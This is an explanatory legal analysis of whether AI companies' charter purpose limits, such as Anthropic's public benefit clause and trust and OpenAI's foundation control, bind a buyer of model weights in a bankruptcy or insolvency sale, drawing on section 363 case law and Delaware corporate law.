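# Bankruptcy sales of AI companies' assets free of charter restrictions

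## Charter limits on an AI company and how an insolvent company is sold

A company that cannot pay its debts may sell everything it owns under court supervision. An AI company's property includes its training data, its contracts for computing power and its model weights, the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some AI companies have promised in their founding documents to develop the technology responsibly or for the benefit of humanity. Those promises bind the company that made them. A buyer of its property has made no such promise, and whether the limits can survive a sale is unsettled in American law. No court appears to have ruled on the question for a developer of the most advanced models, although the chatbot company Character.AI went through a bankruptcy sale in 2026, and older cases about charities and customer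 data offer analogies.

### Charters, purpose clauses and public benefit corporations

A U.S. corporation is formed when its founders file a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with a state, which for most large companies is Delaware. The charter sets the corporation's purpose and its stockholders' rights, and the board and stockholders can later amend it by vote. Most charters state the purpose in one line that allows any lawful business, but some have a purpose clause that commits the company to something narrower, such as a stated public benefit. A purpose limit is any charter provision that restricts what an AI company may do, such as a narrow purpose clause or a duty to stop training a model under set conditions.

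In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the directors work for the stockholders. Young Conaway, a Delaware law firm, wrote in a 2017 treatise on troubled companies that such directors owe no duties to creditors, suppliers, employees or the communities where the company does business. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is also a for-profit company, must balance the stockholders' profit, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Delaware's statute does not set how much weight each gets. A director meets this duty by making an informed decision without a personal stake in it, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts say Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting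 society. There is little experience to go on, because the PBCs that were already publicly traded, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than the leading AI developers.

### The limits at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a Delaware PBC. Its purpose clause commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The company has changed this wording once. Willison (2026) found from certificates filed with the state that the 2021 version referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" instead of the long-term benefit. Anthropic has written that the PBC form gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh the public interest against profit. That description is fair, because the directors must weigh the two but don't have to reach any particular result.

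Anthropic therefore added a second device, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the aim was to commit the company to safety while still allowing profits for investors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a securities filing of November 2, states that the trust holds Class T stock, which has no economic rights and one real power, to elect and remove a majority of the board. The filing also describes a single Class F share, which gives an entity owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. The company tied the new share structure to its initial public offering, which closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026).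 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust's majority.

Under the certificate in force before its public offering, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the transfer of a sufficiently capable model among them. The notice requirement gave the trustees no veto, so they could respond only through the directors they elect, unless the trust agreement gives them further powers. That agreement was not public when loops wrote the post in October 2026.

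OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and took on its PBC structure in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose a restructuring. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the PBC, which now runs the business. Under the conditions listed in Delaware News (2025), the foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. The PBC's mission must also be identical to the foundation's, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most paid work) benefits all of humanity.

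OpenAI's certificate is stricter than the ordinary PBC rule on safety and security. In these matters the directors must consider "only the Mission" and may not consider the stockholders' financial interests, according to a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025). Not for Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, welcomed this as a foundational requirement. No court appears to have decided whether an emergency sale of model weights would count as a safety and security matter. The memorandum also quotes a clause that protects the foundation's special stock, Class N, against changes to the certificate that would disproportionately harm its holder, "including by way of merger or otherwise". This clause probably would not apply to a sale of the company's property, because such a sale would leave the certificate unchanged. Obsolete's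 *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that the foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before any restriction of its governance rights.

None of these provisions obliges either company to pause development. The closest they come is letting the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board stop the release of a new product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported from the Delaware attorney general's statement, but the committee does not have to use this power. The Delaware conditions also commit the PBC to using the principles in the "OpenAI Charter", a 2018 statement that is not a charter in the legal sense. In its original wording, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. That promise depends on OpenAI's own view of the rival and falls well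 short of a rule about when to halt training. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

OpenAI's history also suggests that powers of this kind are hard to use. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts how its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which they wrote had positions for all of them. Altman was back within five days. If the employees had left, OpenAI would have kept its governing documents but lost most of the people whose work those documents governed. OpenAI was solvent at the time, and an insolvent company can also lose its models in a sale.

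### Insolvency and the order of payment

Young Conaway defines two legal senses of "insolvent". A company is insolvent on a cash-flow basis when it cannot pay its debts as they come due, and on a balance-sheet basis when its debts exceed the value of its assets. An AI developer could become insolvent on a cash-flow basis while its models were still worth a great deal, because it owes large fixed sums for computing power. Anthropic is nowhere near that point. By Mowshowitz's count, it had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, and the public offering then sold some $93.5 billion of stock. But Mowshowitz also puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which future revenue will have to cover. A company with commitments that large could run short of cash fairly quickly if its revenue fell.

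A bankruptcy case begins with a petition to a federal court. The company's property then becomes the estate, which is administered for the creditors, and an automatic stay stops most creditors from suing or seizing property on their own. Under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, an outside trustee takes over, usually closes the business, sells its assets and distributes the cash. Under Chapter 11, the business keeps running, and its management stays on as the debtor in possession, with a trustee's powers and duties. The court replaces management with a trustee only for good reason, such as fraud or gross mismanagement.

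A company in Chapter 11 can try to reduce its debt through a plan that its creditors vote on. If it emerges under that plan, it is still the same legal person with the same charter, although the plan can amend the charter. The company can instead sell the business, which puts the charter's purpose limits at the greatest risk.

The directors of a company in Chapter 11 continue to manage it, but they need the court's approval for any transaction outside the ordinary course of business. The stockholders continue to elect the directors, except that, according to Young Conaway, the court can override that right if an election threatens the reorganization or if the company is so deeply insolvent that the stockholders have no real economic stake in it. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation both exercise their control by choosing directors, and the trust's Class T stock never carried an economic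 stake. How a judge would apply the exception to such stock is an open question.

Creditors are paid in a set order. A secured creditor, meaning a lender with a lien on particular property, is paid first from the proceeds of that property. The costs of the bankruptcy case and certain favored debts, including some unpaid wages and taxes, come next. Unsecured creditors, who have no lien, share what is left, and stockholders come last. Under the absolute priority rule, which applies this ranking to Chapter 11 plans, a lower class receives nothing until the classes above it have been paid in full or have agreed to accept less.

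For example, suppose an AI company's property sells for $6 billion. A lender with a $4 billion claim and a lien on all the property is paid in full. Case costs, wages and taxes take another $0.3 billion. That leaves $1.7 billion for unsecured creditors with claims of $8.5 billion, or 20 cents on the dollar, and nothing for stockholders. If a second bidder offers $7 billion, the extra $1 billion all goes to the unsecured creditors, who then recover about 32 cents on the dollar. Any safety condition that kept the second bidder away would therefore cost them that $1 billion. The public benefit named in the charter has no rank of its own in this order of payment because it isn't a debt owed to anyone.

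### From petition to closing

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code allows a debtor in possession or a trustee to sell estate property outside the ordinary course of business, after notice and a hearing. Before filing its petition, the company usually hires an investment bank to look for buyers and tries to sign one as the stalking horse bidder, whose offer sets the floor for a later auction. Some companies file without a stalking horse and look for one during the case.

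Soon after filing, the company asks the judge to approve bidding procedures. These set the deadline for bids, the deposit, the proof of funds bidders must supply and the amount by which a rival must top the first offer. They commonly include a break-up fee, often around 3% of the price, paid to the first bidder (the "stalking horse") if someone else wins.

Creditors then get notice of the sale, usually at least 21 days ahead, though the judge can shorten the period. If the buyer wants to take over a contract, such as a cloud-computing agreement, the other party to it gets a separate notice. Many of these contracts are executory, meaning that both sides still have obligations to perform, and the estate may keep, transfer or reject them within limits.

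If more than one qualified bidder comes forward, the company holds an auction, which may be over in a day. A secured creditor can usually bid the debt owed to it in place of cash. The company selects the highest or otherwise best offer, and often a runner-up in case the winner fails to pay.

At the sale hearing, the judge hears objections, which are usually about whether the company has a sound business reason to sell, whether creditors had proper notice, whether the price is fair and whether the buyer has acted in good faith. If satisfied, the judge signs the sale order, which approves the deal and specifies what the buyer takes and what it is liable for. The order normally transfers the property free and clear, so earlier liens and other interests no longer bind it once the buyer owns it. The sale cannot close for 14 days unless the judge waives the wait, which judges often do. At closing,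 the buyer pays and takes the property, and the company keeps the cash, its remaining debts and any property the buyer did not take.

A section 363 sale often takes one to three months from petition to closing, and it can go much faster. Lehman Brothers filed on September 15, 2008, and sold its North American investment-banking business to Barclays within about a week. General Motors filed on June 1, 2009, and closed the sale of its main business on July 10. These sales can move quickly because, unlike a plan, they do not need a creditor vote. They often have to, because the company is operating on borrowed money and the lender has set dates for the auction and the hearing as a condition of the loan. An AI developer would also have reason to hurry because its researchers could leave for competitors at any time, and its models would lose value as competitors released better ones.

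A company's property can also be sold without a bankruptcy case. In a receivership, a court appoints a receiver to take control of a company or its property, usually outside the Bankruptcy Code. In a foreclosure, a secured creditor seizes and sells the collateral after the company defaults. In an assignment for the benefit of creditors, the company voluntarily hands its property to a person who sells it and pays the creditors from the proceeds.

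Any of these routes can transfer the property to a new owner without transferring the corporation. Anthropic has planned for a different event, a change in who holds the Class T stock. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, the directors would have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose" even if that stock went to someone whom the mission did not bind. But this safeguard applies to Anthropic's own directors. After a sale of all its assets, Anthropic would still have its purpose clause but no model to apply it to, and the weights would belong to another company with its own charter. The remaining question is whether the law or the terms of the sale would oblige the buyer to take on the limits as well.

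## Why a purpose clause does not follow the assets to a buyer

A charter governs how a corporation, its directors and its stockholders deal with one another, but it creates no right in the corporation's property. A buyer therefore takes the property free of the charter's restrictions, just as someone who buys a van from a vegan grocer can use it to deliver meat. This is also true when a solvent company sells its assets, and bankruptcy mainly makes the sale faster and harder to undo. Anyone seeking to hold the buyer to a purpose limit would have to show that the limit is more than an internal rule, and the case law offers little support for that outside disputes over land.

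### The charter in an ordinary sale

Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*, every corporation can sell all of its property "whether or not so provided in the certificate of incorporation". A charter can still restrict a sale, and a stockholder might argue that a purpose clause does so implicitly, because selling a powerful model to a careless buyer would defeat the purpose. Section 124 largely protects the buyer from that argument by providing that a transfer of property is not invalid merely because the corporation lacked the power to make it. A stockholder can ask a court to stop the transfer, and the attorney general can sue to stop unauthorized business, but these remedies are most useful before the deal closes. Afterwards, the corporation can seek damages from the directors who approved it.

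Courts have applied section 124 to completed deals. A post on the Widener Law blog describes a ruling that a stockholder who had not tried to stop a merger beforehand could not later have it declared invalid. The ruling surprised the post's author, who had understood the section to cover only acts beyond the powers that the state gives a corporation. A sale that violated a purpose clause would fit that understanding better than the merger did, so section 124 probably covers it. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Clarifies Ultra Vires Statute*, a law firm's note on a 2012 Delaware decision, adds that stockholders can still sue the directors for breaching their duties.

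The rules for public benefit corporations don't give outsiders a claim either. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a director owes no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over how the directors balance profit and purpose. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and $2 million is far less than 2% of its shares, so a single wealthy investor could meet the threshold. That investor could sue over how Anthropic's directors reached a decision, but would have no claim on the weights or against a company that buys them.

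### Limits on transfer and the bankruptcy estate

A company might try to close this gap with a charter provision that bans transfers, such as one requiring its trustees' approval before it hands over a powerful model's weights. Section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code limits the effect of such a rule. The section defines the estate to include virtually all of the company's legal and equitable interests on the day it files, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026). Under section 541(c)(1), property enters the estate even if an agreement, a transfer instrument or nonbankruptcy law restricts the company's right to transfer it. Delaware courts read a charter as a contract between a corporation and its stockholders, so a judge would probably treat it as an agreement for this purpose.

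Section 541(c)(1) also overrides clauses that take property away from a company because it has become insolvent or filed for bankruptcy. If OpenAI's certificate transferred the weights to the foundation on the day of filing, they would still go into the estate, and section 363(l) would let the trustee sell them despite the clause. The Code's exception for some restrictions on a debtor's beneficial interest in a trust would not apply to weights that a company owns outright.

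Section 541(c)(1) determines which property the estate holds. It does not by itself authorize a sale free of the restriction, and the estate gets no better title than the company had. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson, warns that a free-and-clear order "is only as good as the estate's title". This matters most where the bankrupt company licensed the model from an outside owner, since restrictions in a licence can survive the sale. Where the company trained and owns the model, the only restriction comes from its own charter.

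Judges have sometimes approved a transfer over an outsider's contractual objection. Chen, on the law firm Weil's restructuring blog, describes a Kentucky case about a coal mining lease with a clause against assignment. The bankruptcy court decided that the lease conveyed an interest in land, so the Bankruptcy Code's special rules for executory contracts and leases did not apply. It then authorized the transfer over the lessor's objection under section 363(b), the general power to sell estate property.

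### Whether the limit is an "interest in property"

An opponent of the sale could argue that the purpose limit is an interest in the weights that the buyer must honor. Section 363(f) of the Bankruptcy Code lets the estate sell property free and clear of an outsider's interest in it if the sale meets one of five conditions. The Code does not define "interest", and courts disagree about how much the word covers.

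The broad reading comes from cases about workers' benefits. In the Fourth Circuit's *In re Leckie Smokeless Coal Company* (1996), bankrupt coal companies wanted to sell their assets free of the duty to pay premiums for retired miners' health care. A 1992 federal statute imposed that duty on the companies and their successors in interest. One buyer offered about $1.9 million and insisted on a free-and-clear order, while the sellers' obligations under the statute exceeded $7 million. The retirees' benefit funds argued that their right to premiums was not an interest in the companies' property. The court disagreed, reasoning that the right existed only because the companies had used those assets to mine coal. It also rejected the trial court's still broader view that anyone with a right to demand money from a debtor has an interest in its property.

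The Third Circuit's *In re Trans World Airlines, Inc* (2003) applied the same reasoning to an airline. The decision would bind a bankruptcy court in Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI could both file because they are incorporated there. TWA was selling its business to American Airlines for $742 million. About 2,000 flight attendants held travel vouchers from the settlement of a sex discrimination case over maternity leave, and workers had filed 29 other discrimination charges. The claimants wanted to hold American responsible as TWA's successor. The court held that they had interests in the property because their claims arose from it, since TWA would not have employed them if it had not invested in an airline. It added that the sale could stand even if the claims were not interests, because letting these low-ranking claimants collect from American would leave them better off than creditors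 who could collect only from the sale proceeds.

Some courts confine "interest" to rights in the property itself, such as liens. The Fourth Circuit cited a 1995 Texas bankruptcy court decision that took this position. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, a judge in a later dispute over the same coal statute called the narrow reading a minority view. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, followed the broad reading in the Chrysler case in 2009. The law review article *Successor Liability Issues Within § 363(f)* reports that the Supreme Court vacated that decision as moot. The decision is therefore not binding in the Second Circuit.

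A purpose limit doesn't fit either reading of "interest" well. Under the narrow reading, it is not an interest, because nobody holds a lien or any other right in the weights. Under the broad reading, an opponent of the sale could point out that the limit concerns how the company uses its models, much as the miners' premiums arose from how the coal companies used their mines. But the benefit funds and the flight attendants each had their own right to something of value from the debtor. The nearest equivalents at the AI companies are Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation, and their main power is to choose directors.

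Proving that a purpose clause is an "interest" might not help the opponent much. The broad reading of that word lets sellers cut off more claims, so a judge can remove a limit that counts as an interest. If the limit is not an interest, section 363(f) does not reach it, but nothing else makes the buyer obey it. The main advantage of holding an interest is that the holder can ask the judge, under section 363(e), to prohibit the sale or attach conditions that give the interest "adequate protection", which usually means cash or a replacement lien. A judge could conceivably limit how the buyer uses the assets instead, though there seems to be no precedent for this with an AI model.

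### The five conditions for a free-and-clear sale

If a court did treat the purpose limit as an interest, the seller would have to satisfy only one of these conditions:

1. Law outside bankruptcy permits a sale free of the interest. Delaware law appears to, since it gives every corporation the power to sell all its assets and does not extend the seller's charter to the buyer. This is probably the seller's easiest route.
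2. The holder of the interest consents. Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation might agree to a sale to a buyer it considered responsible. Some courts also treat a holder who receives proper notice and stays silent as having consented.
3. The interest is a lien, and the price is greater than the total value of all liens on the property. A purpose limit secures no debt, so the seller could not use this condition.
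4. The interest is in bona fide dispute. Courts generally look for an objective basis, in fact or in law, for disputing it. No court appears to have recognized a purpose limit as an interest in model weights, so the seller could probably show one without much trouble. The novelty of the opponent's argument would count against it here.
5. A court could compel the holder to accept money in place of the interest.

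The opponent's best argument concerns the condition about money. The Third Circuit found this condition easy to satisfy in the TWA case. A voucher could be exchanged for a seat on an airplane, and TWA had already valued the vouchers for tax purposes. The court held that the discrimination claims could also be satisfied with money, even where the claimants had asked for an injunction. Nobody has a comparable way to price the public's interest in the careful development of AI. An opponent could reasonably argue that money is no substitute for a limit meant to prevent certain uses of a model.

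A lender's lien on the weights could weaken that reply. ABI's *§ 363(f)*, a digest of rulings, reports that a New York bankruptcy court approved a free-and-clear sale of a hotel leasehold in March 2025. The court reasoned that a foreclosure sale was a legal proceeding that could force holders of interests to accept money for them. A lender with a lien on model weights could try the same argument, because it too could foreclose if the company defaulted. The opponent would still have to defeat the seller on every condition, and the seller's first argument, based on Delaware law, does not depend on whether anyone can price the limit.

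### Why land is different

Courts have preserved use restrictions through bankruptcy sales mainly when the property was land. In *Gouveia v. Tazbir* (1994), an Indiana homeowner built a music store on a lot that a recorded covenant restricted to one-story, single-family houses. The neighbors won a permanent injunction in the state courts. The owner then filed for bankruptcy and sought to sell the lot free of the covenant. The Seventh Circuit refused to allow this, holding that the covenant was a property interest and not an executory contract that the estate could reject. Because the neighbors were entitled to insist on an injunction, nobody could compel them to accept money instead. The court also noted that the creditors could have found the covenant in the title records before they lent, and that removing it would give them "an undeserved windfall" at the neighbors' expense.

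A defender of purpose limits can use the court's remark about creditors, because a charter is also a public document, and anyone who lends to Anthropic can find out that its directors must weigh humanity's long-term benefit. But the Indiana covenant barred every owner of the lot from opening a shop there for fifty years, and the owner could not remove it alone. A lender to an AI company learns only that the present directors must balance several interests, under a charter that the board and stockholders can amend.

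Recorded restrictive covenants on real estate survive a bankruptcy sale by default, according to Holland & Hart's *Shedding Burdensome Restrictive Covenants in Real Estate Sales*. Snell & Wilmer's *A Section 363 Sale Does NOT Transfer Property Free and Clear* describes a covenant that resembles what a cautious AI founder might want. Under a 1999 agreement, the city of West Covina, California, had the right to approve any future owner or operator of a car dealership property, and the owner could use the site only for automobile businesses. A bankruptcy judge allowed a sale free of the agreement, but a district judge reversed. WilmerHale's *Sand Traps for the Unwary* discusses a case in which the Nebraska Supreme Court recognized an implied, unrecorded covenant to keep a property as a golf course and declined to find that an earlier bankruptcy sale had removed it.

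Other courts have removed land restrictions. Law Journal Newsletters (2019) describes a 2010 South Carolina case in which the bankruptcy court let a trustee sell land free of a covenant. The court held that changed circumstances defeated the covenant under state law and, alternatively, that its validity was in bona fide dispute. ABI's *In re Signature Developers Inc* describes a trustee who relied on the condition about money to sell lots free of a rule that made the bankrupt developer the only permitted builder. The National Association of Realtors' *Precision Indus., Inc. v. Qualitech Steel SBQ, LLC* recounts that the Seventh Circuit itself, nine years after the music store case, held that a bankruptcy sale had wiped out a tenant's lease. Even for land, then, whether a restriction survives a sale depends on the kind of restriction and on the court.

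Software has no settled equivalent of a land covenant. Local records list the restrictions on each parcel of land, so a buyer can discover them before paying. Delaware files a charter under the corporation's name and does not link it to any model the corporation owns. States keep registries of liens on movable property, but these record debts, not rules about use. American courts have also been reluctant to let restrictions on movable goods bind later owners. Software companies use licences to restrict their customers, but those licences do not restrict the company that owns the software.

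Such a covenant would also need someone who could enforce it. The Indiana neighbors owned houses that the store would affect, but the public that a purpose clause is meant to benefit owns no neighboring property, and Delaware's statute denies the public any claim against the directors. A court might still develop a new rule for AI models, but it would have little existing law to build on. Morgan Lewis found virtually no bankruptcy cases on AI assets as of June 2026, and Baker Donelson notes that the law commonly protects model weights as trade secrets, if it protects them at all.

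### What bankruptcy adds for the buyer

A buyer who would escape the charter in an ordinary sale may still prefer to buy in bankruptcy, partly for speed. TWA filed for bankruptcy on January 10, 2001, the day after American Airlines agreed to buy it, and the court approved the sale on March 12. The sale order also protects the buyer from later suits. ABI's *New Decisions Protecting Purchasers of Assets Under Section 363* explains that a free-and-clear order "cleanses" the assets of other people's claims, which should lead bidders to pay more.

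Those claims often rest on successor liability, the doctrine that sometimes makes a buyer answer for the seller's debts. A buyer of assets normally does not take on these debts, but courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to assume them, if the deal amounts to a merger, if the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or if the parties meant to defraud creditors. The continuation exception could come up in the sale of an AI company, because the buyer might run the same models with the same researchers under a new charter. It would still be a weak basis for arguing that the buyer had inherited the old company's purpose, since successor liability carries over what the seller owed to particular claimants, and a purpose clause creates no debt to the public.

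Buyers usually ask the judge to find that the buyer is not a successor to the company or a continuation of it, and that it bought in good faith. In TWA's case, the bankruptcy court found no basis for successor liability. Its order listed the employment claims that would not follow the assets and barred anyone from pursuing American for claims they had only against TWA. On appeal, the Third Circuit assumed, without deciding, that the claimants had a viable case for successor liability. It upheld the order anyway, partly because American had made the only offer that met the court's procedures and the alternative was probably a piecemeal liquidation.

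The protection is limited when the seller hides a problem. General Motors sold its main business to a new company in 2009. In 2014 the new company began recalling cars with defective ignition switches, many of them built before the bankruptcy, and owners sued it. The sale order appeared to bar their claims, but the Second Circuit let some of them proceed in *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016). Heilman, in *Elliott, et al. v. General Motors LLC*, explains that the old company knew or should have known about the defects and had to notify the owners before the sale order could cut off their claims. An AI company that failed to notify a known holder of rights in its weights would create a similar risk for the buyer. Notice would not turn a purpose clause into such a right. A sale order also does not excuse the buyer from laws that apply to its own conduct after closing.

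Under section 363(m), a sale to a good-faith buyer remains valid even if a higher court reverses its approval, unless a court had put the sale on hold during the appeal. The buyer keeps this protection even if it knew about the appeal. Courts usually find bad faith where there was fraud, collusion or an attempt to take grossly unfair advantage of other bidders. A buyer that knew about the purpose clause and planned to ignore it would probably still count as a good-faith buyer.

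The Supreme Court slightly weakened this protection in *MOAC Mall Holdings LLC v. Transform Holdco LLC* (2023). Sears, the bankrupt retailer, had sold most of its assets to Transform, including the right to decide who would take over its lease at the Mall of America. The landlord objected to Transform's choice and asked the bankruptcy court to pause the transfer while it appealed. The court refused, partly because Transform had promised not to invoke section 363(m). After losing the first appeal, Transform invoked it anyway, arguing that the section left the courts with no power to hear the case. The Supreme Court unanimously held that section 363(m) limits what a successful appeal can achieve but does not take away a court's jurisdiction. A buyer can therefore waive the protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Unanimous Supreme Court Rules Bankruptcy Sale Statute Is Not Jurisdictional*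 (2023) adds that a buyer may also lose it by not raising it early enough.

Few buyers of an AI company are likely to make that mistake, so an opponent would need a court order halting the sale before it closed. The opponent would have the 14-day wait before closing to seek one, unless the judge waived it. A later victory would also be worth less for model weights than for a lease. The landlord could at least hope to get the mall space back, but before an appeal was over, the buyer of a model could have copied the weights, built new products on them or released them to the public.

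## Who can block the sale, in bankruptcy court and outside it

Who can stop a sale before it closes depends on how the company sells. In Chapter 11, the directors normally decide whether to file and whether to propose a sale, and stockholders lose most of their voting rights. Outside bankruptcy, a vote required by the charter can stop some sales, although Delaware narrowed that power in 2023.

### Who decides to file

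Federal law allows a corporation to file for bankruptcy, but state law determines who makes that decision. In Delaware, the board decides unless the charter provides otherwise. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation can therefore influence this first step toward a sale through the directors they choose.

Lenders and investors sometimes bargain for a veto over a company's bankruptcy filing. Lawyers call a share that carries such a veto but has little or no economic value a golden share. In *In re Intervention Energy Holdings, LLC* (2016), Judge Carey of the Delaware bankruptcy court held such a veto void as contrary to federal public policy. An oil and gas company had defaulted on about $140 million of secured notes. In return for the lender's forbearance, it sold the lender one of its 22,000,001 ownership units for $1 and changed its operating agreement to require every unit holder's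 approval for a bankruptcy filing. Five months later it filed without the lender's approval. He reasoned that because the lender was mainly a creditor and owed no duty to anyone but itself, the veto amounted to a waiver of the company's right to seek bankruptcy.

The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result for an investor with more at stake. In *Franchise Svc of North America v. United States Trustee, et al* (King, 2018), an investment bank's subsidiary had paid $15 million for preferred stock in a car rental company. The company's Delaware charter required a majority of each class of stock to approve a bankruptcy filing, but the company filed without holding a vote. It argued that the bank was really a creditor because of $3 million in unpaid fees. The court found it hard to believe that anyone would invest $15 million to protect a $3 million bill, and it upheld the dismissal of the bankruptcy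 case. The court assumed without deciding that Delaware law permits such a clause, because the company had dropped its challenge on that point.

A later Delaware ruling went further than *Intervention Energy*. The law firm Chapman and Cutler reports that in May 2020 bankruptcy judge Mary Walrath refused to enforce a preferred stockholder's veto in the charter of Pace Industries, an auto industry supplier. The stockholder had invested $37 million and was not a creditor, according to the law firm Potter Anderson. Judge Walrath acknowledged that no earlier case was directly on point, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Bankruptcy Court Rules That Bankruptcy Blocking Right in Debtor's Corporate Charter* (2020). She also concluded that a stockholder with such a veto owes the company a fiduciary duty, whereas the Fifth Circuit had found no such duty in its case.

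Anthropic's trust doesn't closely resemble any of these holders. It is not a lender, but it has no money at stake. If its stock carried a direct veto over filing, a Delaware bankruptcy judge might well follow the *Pace* ruling and refuse to enforce the veto, though one bankruptcy judge's decision does not bind the others. A court is more likely to uphold the power to choose directors, because directors owe duties to the company. King quotes an Illinois bankruptcy judge who wrote that a director with power to block a filing "must be subject to normal director fiduciary duties".

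Refusing to file for bankruptcy would not protect the models for long. If a company has stopped paying its debts, three creditors with undisputed claims totaling little more than $20,000 can file an involuntary petition. And until someone files, no automatic stay prevents a lender from seizing its collateral.

### Stockholder votes after the filing

Outside bankruptcy, a Delaware corporation that sells all or substantially all of its assets needs approval from its board and from a majority of its voting stock, under section 271 of the state's corporation law. In a bankruptcy case, section 303 removes the need for the stockholder vote. It lets the company carry out the court's orders, including an order to transfer assets, with the same effect as if the directors and stockholders had agreed unanimously. That wording seems broad enough to replace a special class vote in the charter too. So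 once the judge signs the sale order, neither Anthropic's trust nor any other stockholder can stop the sale by voting against it.

Someone still has to ask the judge for the order. While management runs the estate as debtor in possession, the board normally decides whether to ask. It can look for a buyer with a good safety record, or decline to sell and propose a plan to reorganize the company.

Creditors have several options if the board refuses to sell. They can ask the judge to appoint a trustee, who takes over the directors' powers. They can also wait for the company's exclusive right to propose a plan to expire, after which any creditor can propose a plan that sells the business. That right lasts 120 days unless the judge extends it, to 18 months at most. A secured creditor can ask the judge to lift the stay so that it can foreclose. In Chapter 7, the directors lose control at the start.

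Stockholders keep the right to be heard on any issue in a Chapter 11 case. The trust or the foundation could use that right to argue that a proposed buyer would be careless with the models. The judge would have to consider the objection but could approve the sale anyway.

### Keeping the company and changing its charter

A Chapter 11 plan can let the company that built the models keep them. Section 1123 of the Bankruptcy Code requires a plan to include adequate means of carrying it out, such as keeping the company's property, selling it, or amending the charter. If the company keeps the model weights and the plan doesn't change the charter's purpose clause, the clause continues to bind the directors who control the weights.

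The plan can just as easily delete the clause. Section 303 lets the company make the change under the court's order confirming the plan, without the usual votes. Creditors often receive new stock in exchange for what they are owed, so they may end up owning the company and choosing its board. Old stockholders who receive nothing count as having rejected the plan, but the judge can still confirm it if it is fair to them under the Code's rules. Anthropic's Class T stock has no economic value, so a plan could probably cancel it without paying the trust anything.

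Two other parts of section 1123 could affect a trust that elects directors. The new charter must distribute voting power appropriately among the classes of voting stock. Creditors who had just become stockholders could argue that it is inappropriate for a trust with no money in the company to elect most of the board. The plan's method of choosing directors must also be consistent with the interests of creditors and stockholders and with public policy. The trust could cite public policy in its favor, particularly if regulators supported it. No court appears to have applied either rule to such a trust.

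### The class vote in Stream TV

A dispute at Stream TV, a Delaware company developing 3D screens that work without glasses, shows what a charter vote can do when a company fails outside bankruptcy. The founders, the Rajan family, held most of the Class B stock, which carried ten votes a share. The charter required a separate Class B vote for any "sale, lease or other disposition" of all or substantially all of the company's assets or intellectual property. The clause protected the family's control and had no public purpose, but an AI company could use the same wording to give a safety trust a vote.

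Valihura (2022) wrote the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Stream TV Networks, Inc. v. SeeCubic, Inc*. Eleven years after its founding, Stream had no revenue and had pledged all its assets to two lenders, one owed $6 million and the other more than £50 million. It missed payroll in January 2020 and defaulted on its loans by the end of February. In March, the senior lender sued to foreclose. In May, a committee of two outside directors agreed to assign everything Stream owned to SeeCubic, a new company set up by the lenders. In return, the lenders would cancel their loans. All the common stockholders except the Rajans could exchange their Stream shares for SeeCubic shares at no cost. The Class B holders never voted on the deal.

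Stream, with the Rajans in control again, sued to stop SeeCubic from enforcing the agreement. The Court of Chancery ruled for SeeCubic, holding that section 271 did not apply when an insolvent company transferred its assets to secured creditors. It read the charter's voting requirement the same way. A practical reason was that stockholders who expect to receive nothing from a foreclosure have no incentive to approve the transfer, so a vote would let them hold up the lender.

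The Supreme Court reversed in June 2022. Section 271 applies when a company sells, leases or exchanges its assets, but the charter also covered any "other disposition", which plainly included an assignment to creditors. The court did not have to decide whether section 271 itself required a vote, but it rejected an exception for insolvent companies, finding that no Delaware court had ever adopted one and that the statute would have replaced it anyway. Insolvency alone therefore does not remove a voting requirement in a Delaware company's charter. The court added that section 271 did not block the senior lender's foreclosure suit, which was still pending.

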